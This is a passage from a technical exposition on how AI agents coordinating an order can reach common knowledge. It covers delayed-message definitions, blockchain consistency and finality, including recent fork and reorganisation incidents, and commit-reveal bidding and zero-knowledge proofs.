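Gonczarowski and Moses argue that the demand for simultaneity is an unintended feature of the usual definition, and they propose a new one. It attaches each agent's knowledge to a local event, meaning something that the agent always recognises when it happens. Suppose A's event is sending a message and B's is receiving it. A fact is common knowledge between A as it sends and B as it receives if:

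- each agent knows the fact when its own event happens
- each agent knows, when its own event happens, that the other's event happens at some time and that the other knows the fact then
- the same holds at every further level.

No single moment has to be the one at which both agents know.

They prove that sending a message creates this kind of common knowledge of its content if and only if delivery is guaranteed, meaning that in every possible course of events, either A sends and B receives, or neither happens. The length of the delay doesn't matter. If carrier pigeons always arrive, the content of a note that takes seven or eight hours is common knowledge between the sender when the pigeon leaves and the recipient when it lands.

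Gonczarowski and Moses show that Aumann's theorem about equal estimates still holds under the new definition, as long as the estimates concern something whose truth doesn't change over time.

Gonczarowski and Moses also apply the definition to a family of games based on the two generals. An attack succeeds only if conditions are good and each general starts by a certain deadline, and neither can call off an attack after starting it. The games differ in how the generals learn about conditions and how long messages take. If a failed attack brings an infinite loss, the best equilibrium in every game of the family is for each general to attack as soon as it is common knowledge, in the new sense, that conditions are good and that both generals' local events come early enough. No other pair of strategies that avoids all risk of a failed attack does better. For finite losses, they say that a similar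 result holds with common p-belief, modified in the same way.

In one of these games, the first general's deadline is period 49, but messages to the second general take at least 50 periods to arrive, so the first has to attack before the second has heard anything. The attack still succeeds whenever conditions are good, even though the conditions never become common knowledge in the ordinary sense.

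The new definition doesn't help with lost messages, and Gonczarowski and Moses don't want it to. They think no state that arises in the electronic mail game should be called common knowledge, because the usual benefits of common knowledge disappear there. Their work suggests that A and B should worry less about small differences in delivery time and more about whether a message is sure to arrive before the deadline for reserving. Resending a message makes delivery more likely, but the deadline may still pass before it arrives.

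### Whether coordination needs common knowledge at all

*Uncommon Knowledge* argues that common knowledge was never what made people coordinate. In its example, two generals exchange seventeen messages, all of which arrive, but still stay in camp. They would look ridiculous if they told their king that seventeen messages were too few.

In another of its examples, an angel visits each general separately and truthfully says that the other will attack. Neither general knows what the other has been told, but each has a good reason to attack. If the angels instead appeared to both generals at once and announced that the first message had arrived, its arrival would be common knowledge, but that would not reassure a general who was unsure whether the other would act on it. Each general needs to be confident enough about what the other will do.

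The thesis also challenges a proof in *Reasoning About Knowledge* that the generals attack together only if it is common knowledge that they do. The proof uses models in which, in every situation, each general attacks only if he believes that the other will. This rule is therefore common belief from the start. The thesis constructs models in which the generals have mutual belief in the rule up to any chosen finite level, but not at every level. In these models, they can attack together without common belief that they will.

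That objection is weaker for software. If A and B run a published protocol, its rules may hold in every situation that can arise, and may be common knowledge before the first message. The impossibility result still applies to a designer who wants to guarantee that neither agent ever acts alone. The thesis is more persuasive about agents that choose for themselves and can accept some risk, as A and B can.

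It offers a simpler account of these cases. Each player estimates how likely the other is to act after receiving a given number of messages, and acts once that estimate is high enough. If A has received two confirmations, it knows that B has received at least two messages. If A thinks that 90% of agents in B's position would reserve by then, it goes ahead. Rubinstein's induction doesn't stop A, because A thinks B might not follow it to the end.

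The thesis cites experiments in which people playing the electronic mail game do coordinate, though less often than people who receive information publicly. It suggests that players expect a few messages to be enough, as they normally are in ordinary communication, and that the strange format makes some players hesitate. A and B could coordinate this way only if they had a similar basis for predicting each other.

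## What a blockchain makes known, and to whom

A and B would not need to confirm each other's messages if the supplier posted its undertaking in a public record that they both read. A blockchain can serve as that record, but participants update their copies from messages others send, so delays and lost messages affect the record too. *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol* (Halpern and Pass, 2017) works out what participants can know about one another's copies.

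### Why the copies differ

On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next *block*, a batch of transactions. Sometimes two miners produce rival blocks before either receives the other's. Some participants add one block and some add the other, so the ledger *forks* into two branches. Participants follow the branch that took the most computing work, normally the longer one. When one branch pulls ahead, everyone on the other drops its latest blocks and switches, which is called a *reorganisation*.

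b10c (2026), in *Two block reorg at height 941880*, gives timings for a fork on 23 March 2026. The mining companies AntPool and ViaBTC had each added a block to one branch, while a third company, Foundry, built a rival branch of two blocks and won by adding another. Of 15 monitoring computers, ten had downloaded the whole winning branch within about 34 seconds of the first notice of its third block. The other five took between almost seven and ten minutes. In the same discussion, David Gumberg traces how one more computer spent ten minutes waiting for a missing block from a single peer before it gave up and asked a different one.

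Most participants had no sign that two blocks were competing. Matthias Grundmann's monitoring computer received announcements of AntPool's block from 9,914 peers, but of Foundry's first rival block from only 36. A participant could have found an entry in its own copy of the ledger, confirmed that thousands of others had it too, and still lost it about five minutes later.

### Consistency and growth

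Halpern and Pass treat a ledger as a list of transactions. They call a participant *honest* if it has followed the protocol since it joined. Say that an entry is *T deep* in a copy if at least T entries come after it. Three properties then matter:

- *T-consistency*: once an entry is T deep in one honest participant's copy, every honest participant has it in the same position, at that moment and at all later times.
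- *Δ-weak growth*: if one honest participant's copy has N entries, every honest participant's copy has at least N entries from time Δ later onwards.
- *T-Δ-acceptability*: once an entry is T deep in one honest participant's copy, it is T deep in every honest participant's copy from time Δ later onwards.

Consistency and weak growth together imply acceptability, but consistency alone does not. Suppose T is 6. A's copy has 107 entries and the supplier's undertaking is number 101, so six entries follow it. By consistency, B's copy also has the undertaking at number 101 and always will. But B's copy has only 103 entries, so only two follow the undertaking, and as far as B can tell, a reorganisation might still remove it. B therefore doesn't know that the undertaking is permanent. B will find out only if its copy grows, and A doesn't know when, if ever, that will happen.

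Weak growth ensures that B's copy will have at least 107 entries within Δ, so the undertaking will be six deep there too. A can work this out in advance, without hearing from B.

What the participants gain is a version of Δ-common knowledge that lasts. Let E(F) mean that every honest participant knows F, let □ mean "from now on", and let ○^Δ mean "at time Δ from now". F is *Δ-□-common knowledge* when

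(○^Δ □ E)ⁿ F

holds for every n ≥ 1. From Δ onwards everyone knows F, from Δ onwards everyone knows that from a further Δ onwards everyone will know F, and so on.

Theorem 5.2 of Halpern and Pass links this to the behaviour of the ledger. A protocol is T-Δ-acceptable exactly when the following is always true: if an entry is T deep in one honest participant's copy, then it is Δ-□-common knowledge among the honest participants that the entry is T deep in their own copies. (Acceptability asks slightly less than consistency and growth together, because an honest copy may lack the entry during the first Δ.)

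Every level of knowledge comes from the same guarantee. Once the undertaking is T deep in A's copy, it will be T deep in B's within Δ, and B can then reason about A just as A reasoned about B. In the electronic mail game, by contrast, each further level needed another message, which could get lost.

### Honest participants, newcomers and the chance of failure

Honesty in this sense means following the protocol, not telling the truth. A supplier can follow the protocol perfectly and still post an undertaking it cannot keep. Only the entry's presence on the ledger becomes Δ-common knowledge.

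A participant may also be wrong about its own honesty. Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* describes a failure of Holesky, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, on 24 February 2025. Three of the programs that participants run accepted an invalid block because of a wrong setting, so anyone running them unintentionally stopped following the protocol. Halpern and Pass allow for such cases by replacing "knows F" with "knows that F is true if it is itself honest". The theorem then holds, but it guarantees nothing to a participant with faulty software.

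A blockchain's membership also changes. Ordinary Δ-common knowledge is enough for a fixed group to act within Δ of each other, but it doesn't cover someone who joins next year. The □ in the definition does, because it extends the guarantee to whoever is honest at any later time. An auditor who starts keeping a copy of the ledger long after the supplier's undertaking became T deep will find the undertaking in the same place.

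No protocol that Halpern and Pass knew of met these conditions with certainty. Bitcoin's protocol meets them with high probability if a majority of participants are honest and the mining puzzles are hard enough relative to the longest network delays. A protocol is *T-Δ-ε-acceptable* if, whatever strategy an attacker uses, it remains acceptable throughout the life of the ledger with probability at least 1 − ε. The participants then have the same levels of knowledge as before, provided that nothing has gone wrong.

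That probability applies at the start, whereas common p-belief concerns what each participant believes at a given time. An honest participant that later sees evidence of an attack should trust the ledger less than 1 − ε would suggest.

Some newer protocols do not allow even temporary forks. *Formal Verification of Blockchain Nonforking in DAG-Based BFT Consensus with Dynamic Stake* (Coglio and McCarthy, 2025) gives a computer-checked proof for one in which participants vote with money they have deposited, their *stake*. Its ledger never forks as long as faulty participants always hold less than a third of the stake, even if the whole membership changes at every block. An early version of the real system behind the model had a subtle flaw that would have allowed forks. The proof rules out conflicting copies, but one participant may still be several blocks behind another. The proof does not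 limit how long it stays behind, and without such a limit there is no Δ within which A can expect B to know.

### Signing a contract when an event appears

Halpern and Pass use a game to examine what participants can do with this knowledge. Two players want to sign a contract, but only if some event E has appeared on the ledger. For A and B, E could be the supplier's undertaking. A judge keeps a third copy. In each round, each player looks at its own copy and either signs or waits. The payoffs are:

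- Both players get a high payoff if they both sign within a set window, at least 2Δ long, of E first becoming T deep in the judge's copy.
- If only one signs, that player suffers an infinite loss and the other gets 0.
- A player that signs without E becoming T deep in the judge's copy within the window suffers an infinite loss.
- If neither signs, both get 0.

Suppose each player signs as soon as E is T deep in its own copy, and A's copy is the first to reach that point. E will be T deep in B's copy and the judge's within Δ, so the two signatures come within Δ of each other and inside the judge's window. This plan is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing it. Waiting too long forfeits the high payoff, and signing before E appears risks the infinite loss. Never signing is also an equilibrium, since a player that expects the other not to sign should not sign either.

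Halpern and Pass also argue that if both players think E may never happen, a record that merely spreads information about E can guarantee them the high payoff only if it provides Δ-common knowledge of this kind.

They say their examples extend to ledgers with probabilistic guarantees, but the infinite loss would have to be made finite, because an infinite loss outweighs every possible gain if there is any chance of signing alone. With finite losses, the players can accept some risk, as A and B can in the joint order.

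The players in this game sign outside the ledger. If they had to post their signatures on it, they would need *Δ′-liveness* as well as consistency and growth. Δ′-liveness means that an entry submitted by an honest participant appears within time Δ′. Without it, a ledger could be consistent and keep growing but never include anything that A submits.

A contract might instead set its deadline in blocks, for example by requiring both signatures within 20 blocks of E. If the ledger grew fast enough, other people's transactions could fill all 20 blocks before A's signature got in. The players then need an upper limit on how fast the ledger grows as well as a lower one.

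Posting signatures on the ledger lets the players do without a judge. Whether both have signed becomes a fact about the ledger, so it is Δ-common knowledge once the signatures are T deep. Halpern and Pass leave open which properties other kinds of contract require.

### Blocks that arrive too early

Brünnler, Flumini and Studer (2017), in *A Logic of Blockchain Updates*, study how a single participant's beliefs change as blocks arrive. In their model, each block has a position number and a statement. A participant whose copy has l blocks treats a new one as follows:

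- If its number is l or lower, the participant ignores it.
- If its number is l + 1, the participant attaches it, unless its statement contradicts what the participant already believes.
- If its number is higher, the participant stores it until the missing blocks arrive.

Suppose A's copy is empty and block 2 arrives first, with the statement "The supplier is bound". A stores the block but does not yet believe the statement. Block 1 then arrives with a statement about an unrelated delivery. A attaches both blocks and now believes that the supplier is bound, although block 1 did not mention the supplier.

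In public announcement logic, every announcement takes effect immediately. Brünnler and colleagues allow an agent to receive a statement that it cannot use yet. Their updates also never leave an agent with contradictory beliefs, whereas repeatedly announcing a Moore sentence in public announcement logic can.

Blocks with different numbers lead to the same beliefs whatever order they arrive in. But if A and B receive two rival blocks with the same number in opposite orders, each attaches the one it saw first and ignores the other. Their disagreement is permanent because the logic does not model forks or reorganisations, and participants never give up a belief. The logic also leaves out beliefs about other participants' beliefs. Brünnler and colleagues list forks and common knowledge as future work. Halpern and Pass's consistency condition rules out this kind of lasting disagreement between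 honest participants.

### T, Δ and ε in practice

Halpern and Pass count T in transactions, while Bitcoin users count blocks and customarily treat a payment as settled after six. AntPool's block in the March 2026 fork held about 4,500 transactions, so six blocks of that size make T roughly 27,000. A new block appears every ten minutes on average, so the wait is about an hour.

Δ is the separate delay between the entry becoming T deep in one honest copy and becoming T deep in all of them. Brünnler and colleagues cite an average of 6.5 seconds for a Bitcoin block to reach a participant, but Δ has to cover the slowest honest participant. In the March fork, the computer that waited on a single peer still had a shorter copy than the others almost ten minutes later, so a Δ much below ten minutes would have been too short.

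The size of ε depends mostly on how much computing power an attacker has. If the attacker controls a share q of the total, with q below one half, and starts z blocks behind, the chance of ever catching up is

(q / (1 − q))^z.

With z = 6, this is about 2 in a million if the share is 10%, 0.6% if it is 30%, and 30% if it is 45%. These figures are for a single attempt, whereas ε covers every attempt in the ledger's life.

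Forks also happen without an attacker, and the frequency of shallow forks is a poor guide to the frequency of deeper ones. In the discussion that b10c started, Anthony Towns estimated that two-block forks occur about once in 150,000 blocks, or every three years. If one-block forks happen once in a thousand blocks and are independent, two-block forks should happen only once in a million blocks. Towns suggested that delays inside mining companies might explain part of the difference. Anyone who estimates ε by multiplying the chances of shallow forks may get a figure much too low.

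On Ethereum, participants vote on blocks in proportion to their stake, and a block becomes final after two rounds of voting in which at least two-thirds of the stake supports it. Basis Desk's *Single-Slot Finality on Ethereum, Explained* (2026) puts the wait at 12.8 to 19.2 minutes, or two to three *epochs* of 32 twelve-second slots each. Undoing a final block is possible but extremely expensive, because the attackers would lose a large part of their stake.

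Ethereum takes about 16 minutes on average to make a block final, which may be slow for an AI agent. *Ethereum’s Four-Minute Finality Plan Could Cut Settlement Costs* (Jones, 2026) reports a proposal to shorten this to four minutes by separating the votes that choose the latest block from the votes that make blocks final. Solana, another blockchain, is aiming for 150 milliseconds, but *What Solana’s 150-Millisecond Finality Actually Guarantees* (Brooks, 2026) points out that this depends on how much stake takes part and on network conditions.

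Both ledgers and the smaller currency Monero have had recent failures. Prysm is a program that many Ethereum participants run, and its developers' *Mainnet postmortems* cover the failures on Ethereum. ForkLog (2025) reported the one on Monero.

| Date | Ledger | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | Ethereum | Finality stopped for 4 epochs, about 25 minutes |
| 12 May 2023 | Ethereum | Finality stopped for 9 epochs, almost an hour |
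| 14 September 2025 | Monero | A rival branch replaced 18 blocks |
| 4 December 2025 | Ethereum | 248 of 1,344 blocks were missing, but finality continued |
| 23 March 2026 | Bitcoin | A rival branch replaced 2 blocks |

The Monero failure was an attack in which a mining group called Qubic built a branch in secret and released it once it was longer than the public one. ForkLog reported 117 invalidated transactions. The reorganisation went deeper than the ten blocks, about 20 minutes, that Monero users must wait before spending coins they have received. Unlike in the Bitcoin fork, where participants' copies disagreed for some minutes, the public copies of Monero's ledger could all have agreed on the entries that the reorganisation then removed.

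Qubic did not need a lasting majority. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) estimates that Qubic produced 23.38% of blocks on average, though its share approached or briefly exceeded half in some hours. By the formula above, an attacker with 23.38% has about 7 chances in a million of catching up from ten blocks behind. With 40%, the chance is 1.7%, and Qubic could try repeatedly. A ledger can therefore be much more vulnerable in some hours than an attacker's average share suggests.

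The cost did not stop Qubic either. Lee and Kim find that in its attack periods and the gaps after them, Qubic earned 4% fewer blocks than it would have by mining honestly. They suggest that publicity may have been worth more to Qubic than the lost blocks. *Monero community input needed* asked users about a temporary defence in which participants would accept checkpoints distributed through the internet's domain name system. Checkpoints could prevent deep reorganisations, but participants would have to trust whoever published them.

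In the Ethereum delays of May 2023, by contrast, entries that were already final stayed final, but new ones were slow to become final because too few participants were voting. Participation fell to 40% on the first day and 30.7% on the second. If the supplier had posted an undertaking as the second delay began, everyone could have seen it for about an hour before it became final.

The December 2025 fault hit nearly all participants running Prysm's program and cut participation to 75%. The *Post Fusaka issues summary* reports that blocks took a very long time to arrive and many short branches appeared. According to Prysm, finality would have stopped if a program used by more than a third of the network had failed in this way. A faulty program used by more than two-thirds could make an invalid chain final. Days after the incident, a rival program, Lighthouse, may have had over 56% of the network.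 Participants who run the same program can all fail together, so even a large number of honest operators may not keep the network reliable.

### A record is not an announcement

Even a perfect ledger would not guarantee that A and B know what the supplier has posted. Halpern and Pass treat everything in a participant's copy of the ledger as something that participant knows. This is reasonable for the program that maintains the copy, but an AI agent that negotiates orders is usually a separate program and learns of an entry only if it checks the ledger.

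Suppose the supplier's undertaking is final and A has read it, but A doubts that B looked before the deadline. If the doubt is large enough, A holds back, just as it did when each agent had read the undertaking alone. A needs B to have read the entry but knows only that B could have. Posting would be close to a public announcement if both agents were sure to check the ledger every minute and this was common knowledge between them.

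The same gap appears in van der Meyden's *A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature* (2021). In his logic, if one party has signed a text, every party assents to the fact that it did. He derives from this that once two parties have signed a contract, they assent to its terms, assent to each other's assent, and so on without end. The same reasoning applies to everyone else in society, most of whom have never heard of the contract. He concedes that a party may not have seen the signature, and suggests reading "assents" as "would agree if shown all the evidence". On that reading, the signatures on a blockchain establish what nobody could reasonably deny in court, but not what anybody knows today.

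An agent that keeps no copy of the ledger has to ask someone who does, often a company that sells access. Halpern and Pass's guarantee then covers the company at most, and the agent knows only what the company told it. The company's copy may be out of date, like the copy on the computer that waited ten minutes for one peer. A dishonest company could also give A and B different answers. If A and B use the same honest company, they will probably see the same entries, but they will both be wrong when it is.

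Agents may also read an entry and misunderstand it. Van der Meyden assumes that all parties agree on what a signed text means, but notes that with smart contracts even the developers may find it hard to tell what the code can do. He describes how the creator of a smart contract could exploit this by signing a statement of what it means, which a customer relies on, and then producing a different signed statement in a later dispute. One remedy is to record the interpretation in the same entry as the code, so that there is only one version to rely on.

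### Dealing with agents through a ledger

For a person who deals with AI agents through a ledger, the ledger is more dependable as evidence than as a way to notify others. If a supplier posted its promise and the entry became final, the buyer can expect to find it there in a dispute months later, but cannot infer that the supplier's agent, or anyone else's, had read a particular entry by a particular time.

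Deadlines should allow for failures as well as the usual wait. If a buyer posts a change to an order on Ethereum at noon, it will normally be final by about 12:20, but a delay like that of 12 May 2023 could push this past one o'clock. A contract that puts the change into effect at 12:20 therefore risks doing so before the change is final. Waiting until two o'clock would have allowed enough time for both of the 2023 delays.

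If a buyer needs to know that an agent has received a notice, one signed reply from the agent quoting the ledger entry is enough. The reply shows that the holder of the agent's key signed a text containing the notice, but the agent may have misread the notice, and its principal may never have seen it.

If both sides have to act, a chain of such replies would bring back the problem of the electronic mail game. They can avoid it by each signing a separate copy (a "counterpart") of a contract that takes effect only if both sign. If A signs a joint reservation on these terms and B never looks at the ledger, neither is bound, so A does not end up reserving capacity alone.

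## Sealed commitments and zero-knowledge proofs: who is convinced of what

B can read anything that A posts in plain text on a public ledger. When A needs to keep something hidden, it can use a cryptographic commitment to fix a choice before B can see it, or a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact without handing over the data behind it.

### Commit and reveal

Suppose the supplier has one early delivery slot left and will sell it to whichever of A and B bids more, for the amount it bid. The slot is worth 10 to A and 8 to B. If A openly bids 5, B can bid 6 and take it. Whoever bids first is at a disadvantage, so the agents need a way to bid simultaneously even though one message always arrives before the other.

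To seal a bid m, A picks a long random value r, computes the hash

c = H(m, r)

and posts c. B seals its own bid in the same way. When both hashes are final, each agent reveals its bid and its random value, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one on the ledger.

The scheme is *hiding* if nobody can work out m from c. It is *binding* if A cannot find a different bid and random value that give the same c.

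The random value r keeps the bid hidden. If A posted the hash of its bid alone, B could hash every plausible bid until one matched, and a computer can hash a million prices in about a second. If r has 256 random bits, B also has to guess r from about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. The random value also needs a fixed length. Otherwise A could hash the digits 50731… and later claim either a bid of 5 with the random value 0731… or a bid of 50 with the random value 731….

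B can cheat without working out A's bid from the hash. It can copy the hash, wait for A to reveal, and then reveal the same bid and random value. In the auction this only produces a tie, but B would always win a game in which it gained by matching A's choice. The agents can prevent this by including the bidder's name in the message they hash.

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If only one bid fits c, someone with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every possibility. If several bids fit, A could use the same power to switch between them. So at least one property must rest on the limits of real computers, and with ordinary hashes people rely on those limits for both.

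*Knowledge and Security* (2013) compares an encrypted message to a locked box, which someone can hold without being able to see inside. A sealed bid is similar, except that B cannot be sure the box contains a bid, because A might have posted a random string that it cannot open.

| Stage | What B knows | What B does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A's hash is final | A can reveal at most one bid | What the bid is, whether there is one, whether A will reveal it |
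| A has revealed | What the bid was, and that A fixed it before seeing B's | Whether A will pay |

### Refusing to reveal

One agent has to reveal last, and it sees the result before deciding whether to reveal at all. Suppose B bid 7 and A then reveals a bid of 2, so B could have won with 3. If the supplier held a new auction whenever a bidder didn't reveal, B could refuse to reveal and try again.

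The supplier can remove this temptation by ignoring unopened bids, because B then earns 8 − 7 = 1 by revealing its bid and nothing by staying silent. But B could enter under three names with sealed bids of 3, 5 and 7, wait for A to reveal its bid of 2, and open only the 3.

A smart contract can make this unprofitable by holding a deposit for each sealed bid and keeping it if the bid is unopened at the deadline. Hiding the 7 saves B 2, and hiding the 5 saves it another 2, so any deposit above 2 per bid is enough. In practice, it is hard to know in advance how much an agent might gain by leaving a bid unopened. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* warns that penalties work badly when rare payoffs are very large, and mentions exploits of such imbalances that caused losses of $20 million. Deposits can also punish honest agents, who may lose them if the deadline is too tight and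 the ledger is slow.

A *timed commitment* lets other agents open B's bid without B's cooperation, through a computation that takes, say, an hour and that extra computers cannot speed up. The bid stays hidden only until the fastest available machine could finish the computation, so all the bids must be in before then. A also needs some assurance that the computation will produce a valid bid, which B can provide with a zero-knowledge proof.

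### How a zero-knowledge proof works

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover exchanges messages with another party, the verifier, and so gives evidence that a theorem is true and that the prover knows a proof of it. Blum (1986), in *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It*, describes this evidence as very convincing but not certain.

Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, works through an example with graphs. A graph is a set of numbered dots, with lines between some of them. Suppose the supplier has published two large graphs, G₀ and G₁, and claims that they are the same graph with the dots renumbered. It knows the renumbering and wants to convince A of the claim without revealing it. They repeat the following round:

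1. The supplier renumbers G₁ at random and sends A the result, H.
2. A tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁, and asks how to renumber that graph to get H.
3. The supplier sends the renumbering, and A checks it.

A zero-knowledge proof must have three properties.

*Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince an honest verifier of a true claim. Here, the supplier knows how to get from G₀ to G₁ and from G₁ to H, so it can answer either request.

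*Soundness* means that a cheating prover will almost certainly fail. If the graphs are different, H can match at most one of them, so the supplier has at best an even chance of answering correctly in each round. Its chance of passing n rounds is at most 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier could have produced the whole conversation without the prover, using a program called a *simulator*. In the example, the simulator guesses which graph A will ask about, renumbers that graph at random and presents the result as H. If A asks about the other graph, the simulator discards the attempt and tries again. When the claim is true, H looks the same whichever graph it came from, so the guess is right half the time, whatever rule A uses to choose. The finished record has exactly the same probability distribution as a real one. A therefore can't work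 out anything from talking to the supplier that it couldn't have worked out alone. The formal definition in *Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations* (2021) requires a simulator for every efficient verifier, including dishonest ones, but only requires that no efficient program can tell the simulated conversation from the real one.

The supplier has also shown that it knows the renumbering. If it could answer both requests for the same H, anyone could combine the two answers to find the renumbering that turns G₀ into G₁. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity*, Feige, Fiat and Shamir used proofs of this kind to build identification schemes, in which people identify themselves by showing that they know a secret.

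Computers can quickly find the renumbering for most graphs, so the example is useful mainly for teaching. But Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson proved that if secure commitments exist, every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, has a zero-knowledge proof. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* calls this the most important result on zero knowledge. Their method uses a map-colouring problem, in which the prover must colour the dots of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. The prover shuffles the colours, seals the colour of every dot and opens only the two at the ends of a line that the verifier picks. They repeat this many times, with a fresh shuffle each time.

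This proof relies on its commitments being both binding and hiding. Binding stops the prover from changing a colour after hearing the verifier's choice, which would let it prove false claims. Hiding keeps the verifier from seeing through the seals and learning the colouring. *On the Round Complexity of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* describes the links between binding and soundness, and between hiding and zero knowledge, as a common intuition in designing such proofs.

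In the auction, B could use such a proof to show that it can open its hash to a bid between 0 and 10. That would rule out the random string, though B could still refuse to open the bid.

### What the verifier knows afterwards

The usual definition of knowledge fits these proofs badly. Under that definition, A does not know that the claim is true even after 20 successful rounds, because A cannot rule out that the supplier guessed every coin toss. Yet if the claim is true, an ideal reasoner would have known it from the start, because it could work out the answer from the graphs.

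*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Tuttle, 1988) defines interactive proofs using "practical knowledge", a weaker notion of knowledge that allows for limited computing power and a small chance of error.

Fischer and Zuck (1987) had proposed a similar weakening in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*. In their definition, an agent knows a fact relative to an efficient program if the program confirms the fact using only what the agent has seen. The program may answer "don't know" but must never be wrong. If it is allowed occasional errors, the agent has a belief with a stated degree of confidence. That confidence must hold for every strategy a cheating prover might use, because the verifier has no realistic way to assign probabilities to those strategies.

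Unlike knowledge in the usual sense, this weaker kind can include false beliefs, and extra information can lower an agent's confidence in what it believes. Even when the program is never wrong, an agent may not know what it knows, because it can be hard to compute how often a randomised program would answer "don't know". This is a problem for common knowledge, which requires every agent to know that it knows the fact.

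The soundness error is the chance that a false claim would pass, not the probability that the claim is false. If A initially gave the supplier's claim a one-in-a-million chance of being true, 20 successful rounds would raise that to about 51%, and 40 would make A almost certain that it was true.

Halpern, Moses and Tuttle left open how to express zero knowledge in terms of what the verifier knows. *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* (Halpern, Pass and Raman, 2009) gives a formula that does this. As Wang explains it, the verifier knows a fact about the starting situation, in their sense, if it can produce efficiently checkable evidence for it. A proof is zero knowledge exactly when, for every such fact, a verifier that can produce the evidence with some probability during or after the conversation could have done so beforehand with almost the same probability. It would do this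 by running the simulator and extracting the evidence from the simulated conversation.

A proof of knowledge gives A a belief about the supplier's knowledge. *A logic of interactive proofs* (Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer, 2021) represents this belief as the verifier's justification for "the prover knows the fact". For any k, a run of sufficiently high difficulty n provides the justification with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ if the prover has the evidence, and at most 1/nᵏ if it does not. The logic includes only the prover and the verifier, so it does not cover what B learns.

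### Convincing more than one agent

Suppose A shows B the record of all 20 rounds. B has no reason to be convinced, because A could have made the record with the simulator. A was convinced because it chose each request after receiving H, but the record cannot prove that order. Watching the exchange live would not help B either, because A and the supplier might have agreed on the coin tosses in advance.

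B can be convinced if it helps toss the coin. After the supplier sends H, A and B each seal a 0 or a 1, then reveal their numbers. They ask about G₀ if the numbers match and G₁ if they differ. If both agents reveal and at least one chose at random, the supplier cannot predict the request. This convinces A and B, but not an auditor who reads the record a year later.

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir replaced the verifier's coin with a hash function. The supplier prepares the graphs for all the rounds at once, hashes them together with the claim, and uses the digits of the hash as the coin tosses. Changing any graph changes the hash unpredictably, so the supplier cannot choose its own questions. The result is a *non-interactive proof*, a single message that anyone can check at any time.

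However, the supplier can now make as many attempts as it likes in private. With 20 rounds, about a million attempts would be enough to find a set of questions it could answer falsely. With 128 rounds, it would need about 10³⁸.

Many non-interactive proofs can also be checked much faster than the computation they concern can be run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) points out that people in the blockchain industry often apply the label "ZK" to proofs that are short but not zero-knowledge. An agent with private data should therefore check that a proof system hides the data before relying on that system.

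A *designated-verifier proof* is also a single message, but it convinces only one chosen agent. Suppose the supplier wants to convince A alone that it has enough stock. The supplier proves the statement "I have the stock, or I know A's private key" without revealing which part is true. A has kept its key secret, so A concludes that the supplier has the stock. B cannot conclude this, because A knows the key and could have made the proof itself.

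This protection fails if A can show that it could not have made the proof. For example, A's key might be locked in hardware that demonstrably uses it only to sign orders. B would then know that the proof came from someone else, and might find it as convincing as A does.

| Proof that the supplier has the stock | Whom it convinces | Can it make the fact common knowledge between A and B? |
|---|---|---|
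| Interactive, with A choosing the questions | A | No |
| Designated-verifier, made for A | A | No |
| Publicly checkable, sent only to A | A, and anyone A shows it to | No, unless A shares it openly with B |
| Publicly checkable, posted where both are known to look | A and B | Yes, within the limits of the channel |

The supplier could give A and B separate private proofs. Both would then believe that it has the stock, but A would have only B's word that B had received a convincing proof. If A thought the probability that B had received one was 0.6, A would hold back, just as it did when each agent had read the undertaking alone. If the proof is publicly checkable, A can run the same check that B will run, so it knows what result B will get. Posting the proof where both agents are known to look then works much like a public announcement.

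### Keeping common knowledge within a group

Agents often have good reason to avoid transferable proofs. If the supplier signs a special offer to A with an ordinary signature, A can show it to a rival supplier and ask for a better price. With a designated-verifier signature, the rival cannot tell whether the offer is real or A made it up.

Jain, Siddarth and Weyl (2023), in *Plural Publics*, argue that groups need to share common knowledge internally while keeping it from spreading. People rely on context that everyone in the conversation approximately knows to be shared, and they may stop speaking freely if others can take their words out of that context. Group chats serve this purpose poorly because members can easily forward messages and can't tell how many of the others are paying attention. Ledgers are better at establishing common knowledge among machines, but Jain and colleagues consider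 it an open question whether the people operating those machines share it.

They suggest combining ledgers with deniable messages, which outsiders cannot authenticate. For example, a supplier could use a designated-verifier proof for two agents, A and B. In a channel that both watch, it posts a proof of "I have the stock, or I know the private keys of both A and B". A has not shared its key, so it knows the second part is false and is convinced that the supplier has the stock. B is convinced for the same reason, and each can work out that the other is. An outsider who obtains the proof cannot rule out that A and B made it together. The supplier's stock can become common knowledge between A and B without either being able to prove it to anyone else.

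Deniability does not prevent leaks, because a rival that trusts A may believe what A tells it without proof. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that criminal organisations could use the same tools to protect their secrets. But they expect deniability to become more effective as convincing machine-made content spreads, because people will be less willing to believe anything they cannot verify.

### What the agents must already have in common

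A publicly checkable proof can make a fact common knowledge only if several other things are already common knowledge. For example, the agents have to agree on exactly what the proof proves. If the supplier proves that its stock covered the order when it posted the proof, B might wrongly conclude that the stock will cover the order on the delivery date.

Many proof systems also need a setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers. In some of these systems, anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs of false statements. A may trust the people who ran the setup while B does not.

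The agents then need a correct verifying program. If A and B run different versions, a bug may lead one to accept a proof that the other rejects. Finally, they must trust the hardness assumption, the belief that certain problems are too hard for any real computer to solve. For the hashes in standard use, this belief rests on years of failed attacks rather than a mathematical proof. If B hears of a new attack before A, B may stop relying on such proofs while A still expects B to accept them.

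Even if A is fully convinced by the proof, small doubts about whether B shares all four of these things can stop the joint order. If A assigns each a probability of 0.93 and treats them as independent, the probability that all four hold is about 0.748, just below the 0.75 that A needs.

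## Smart contracts as commitments that others can check

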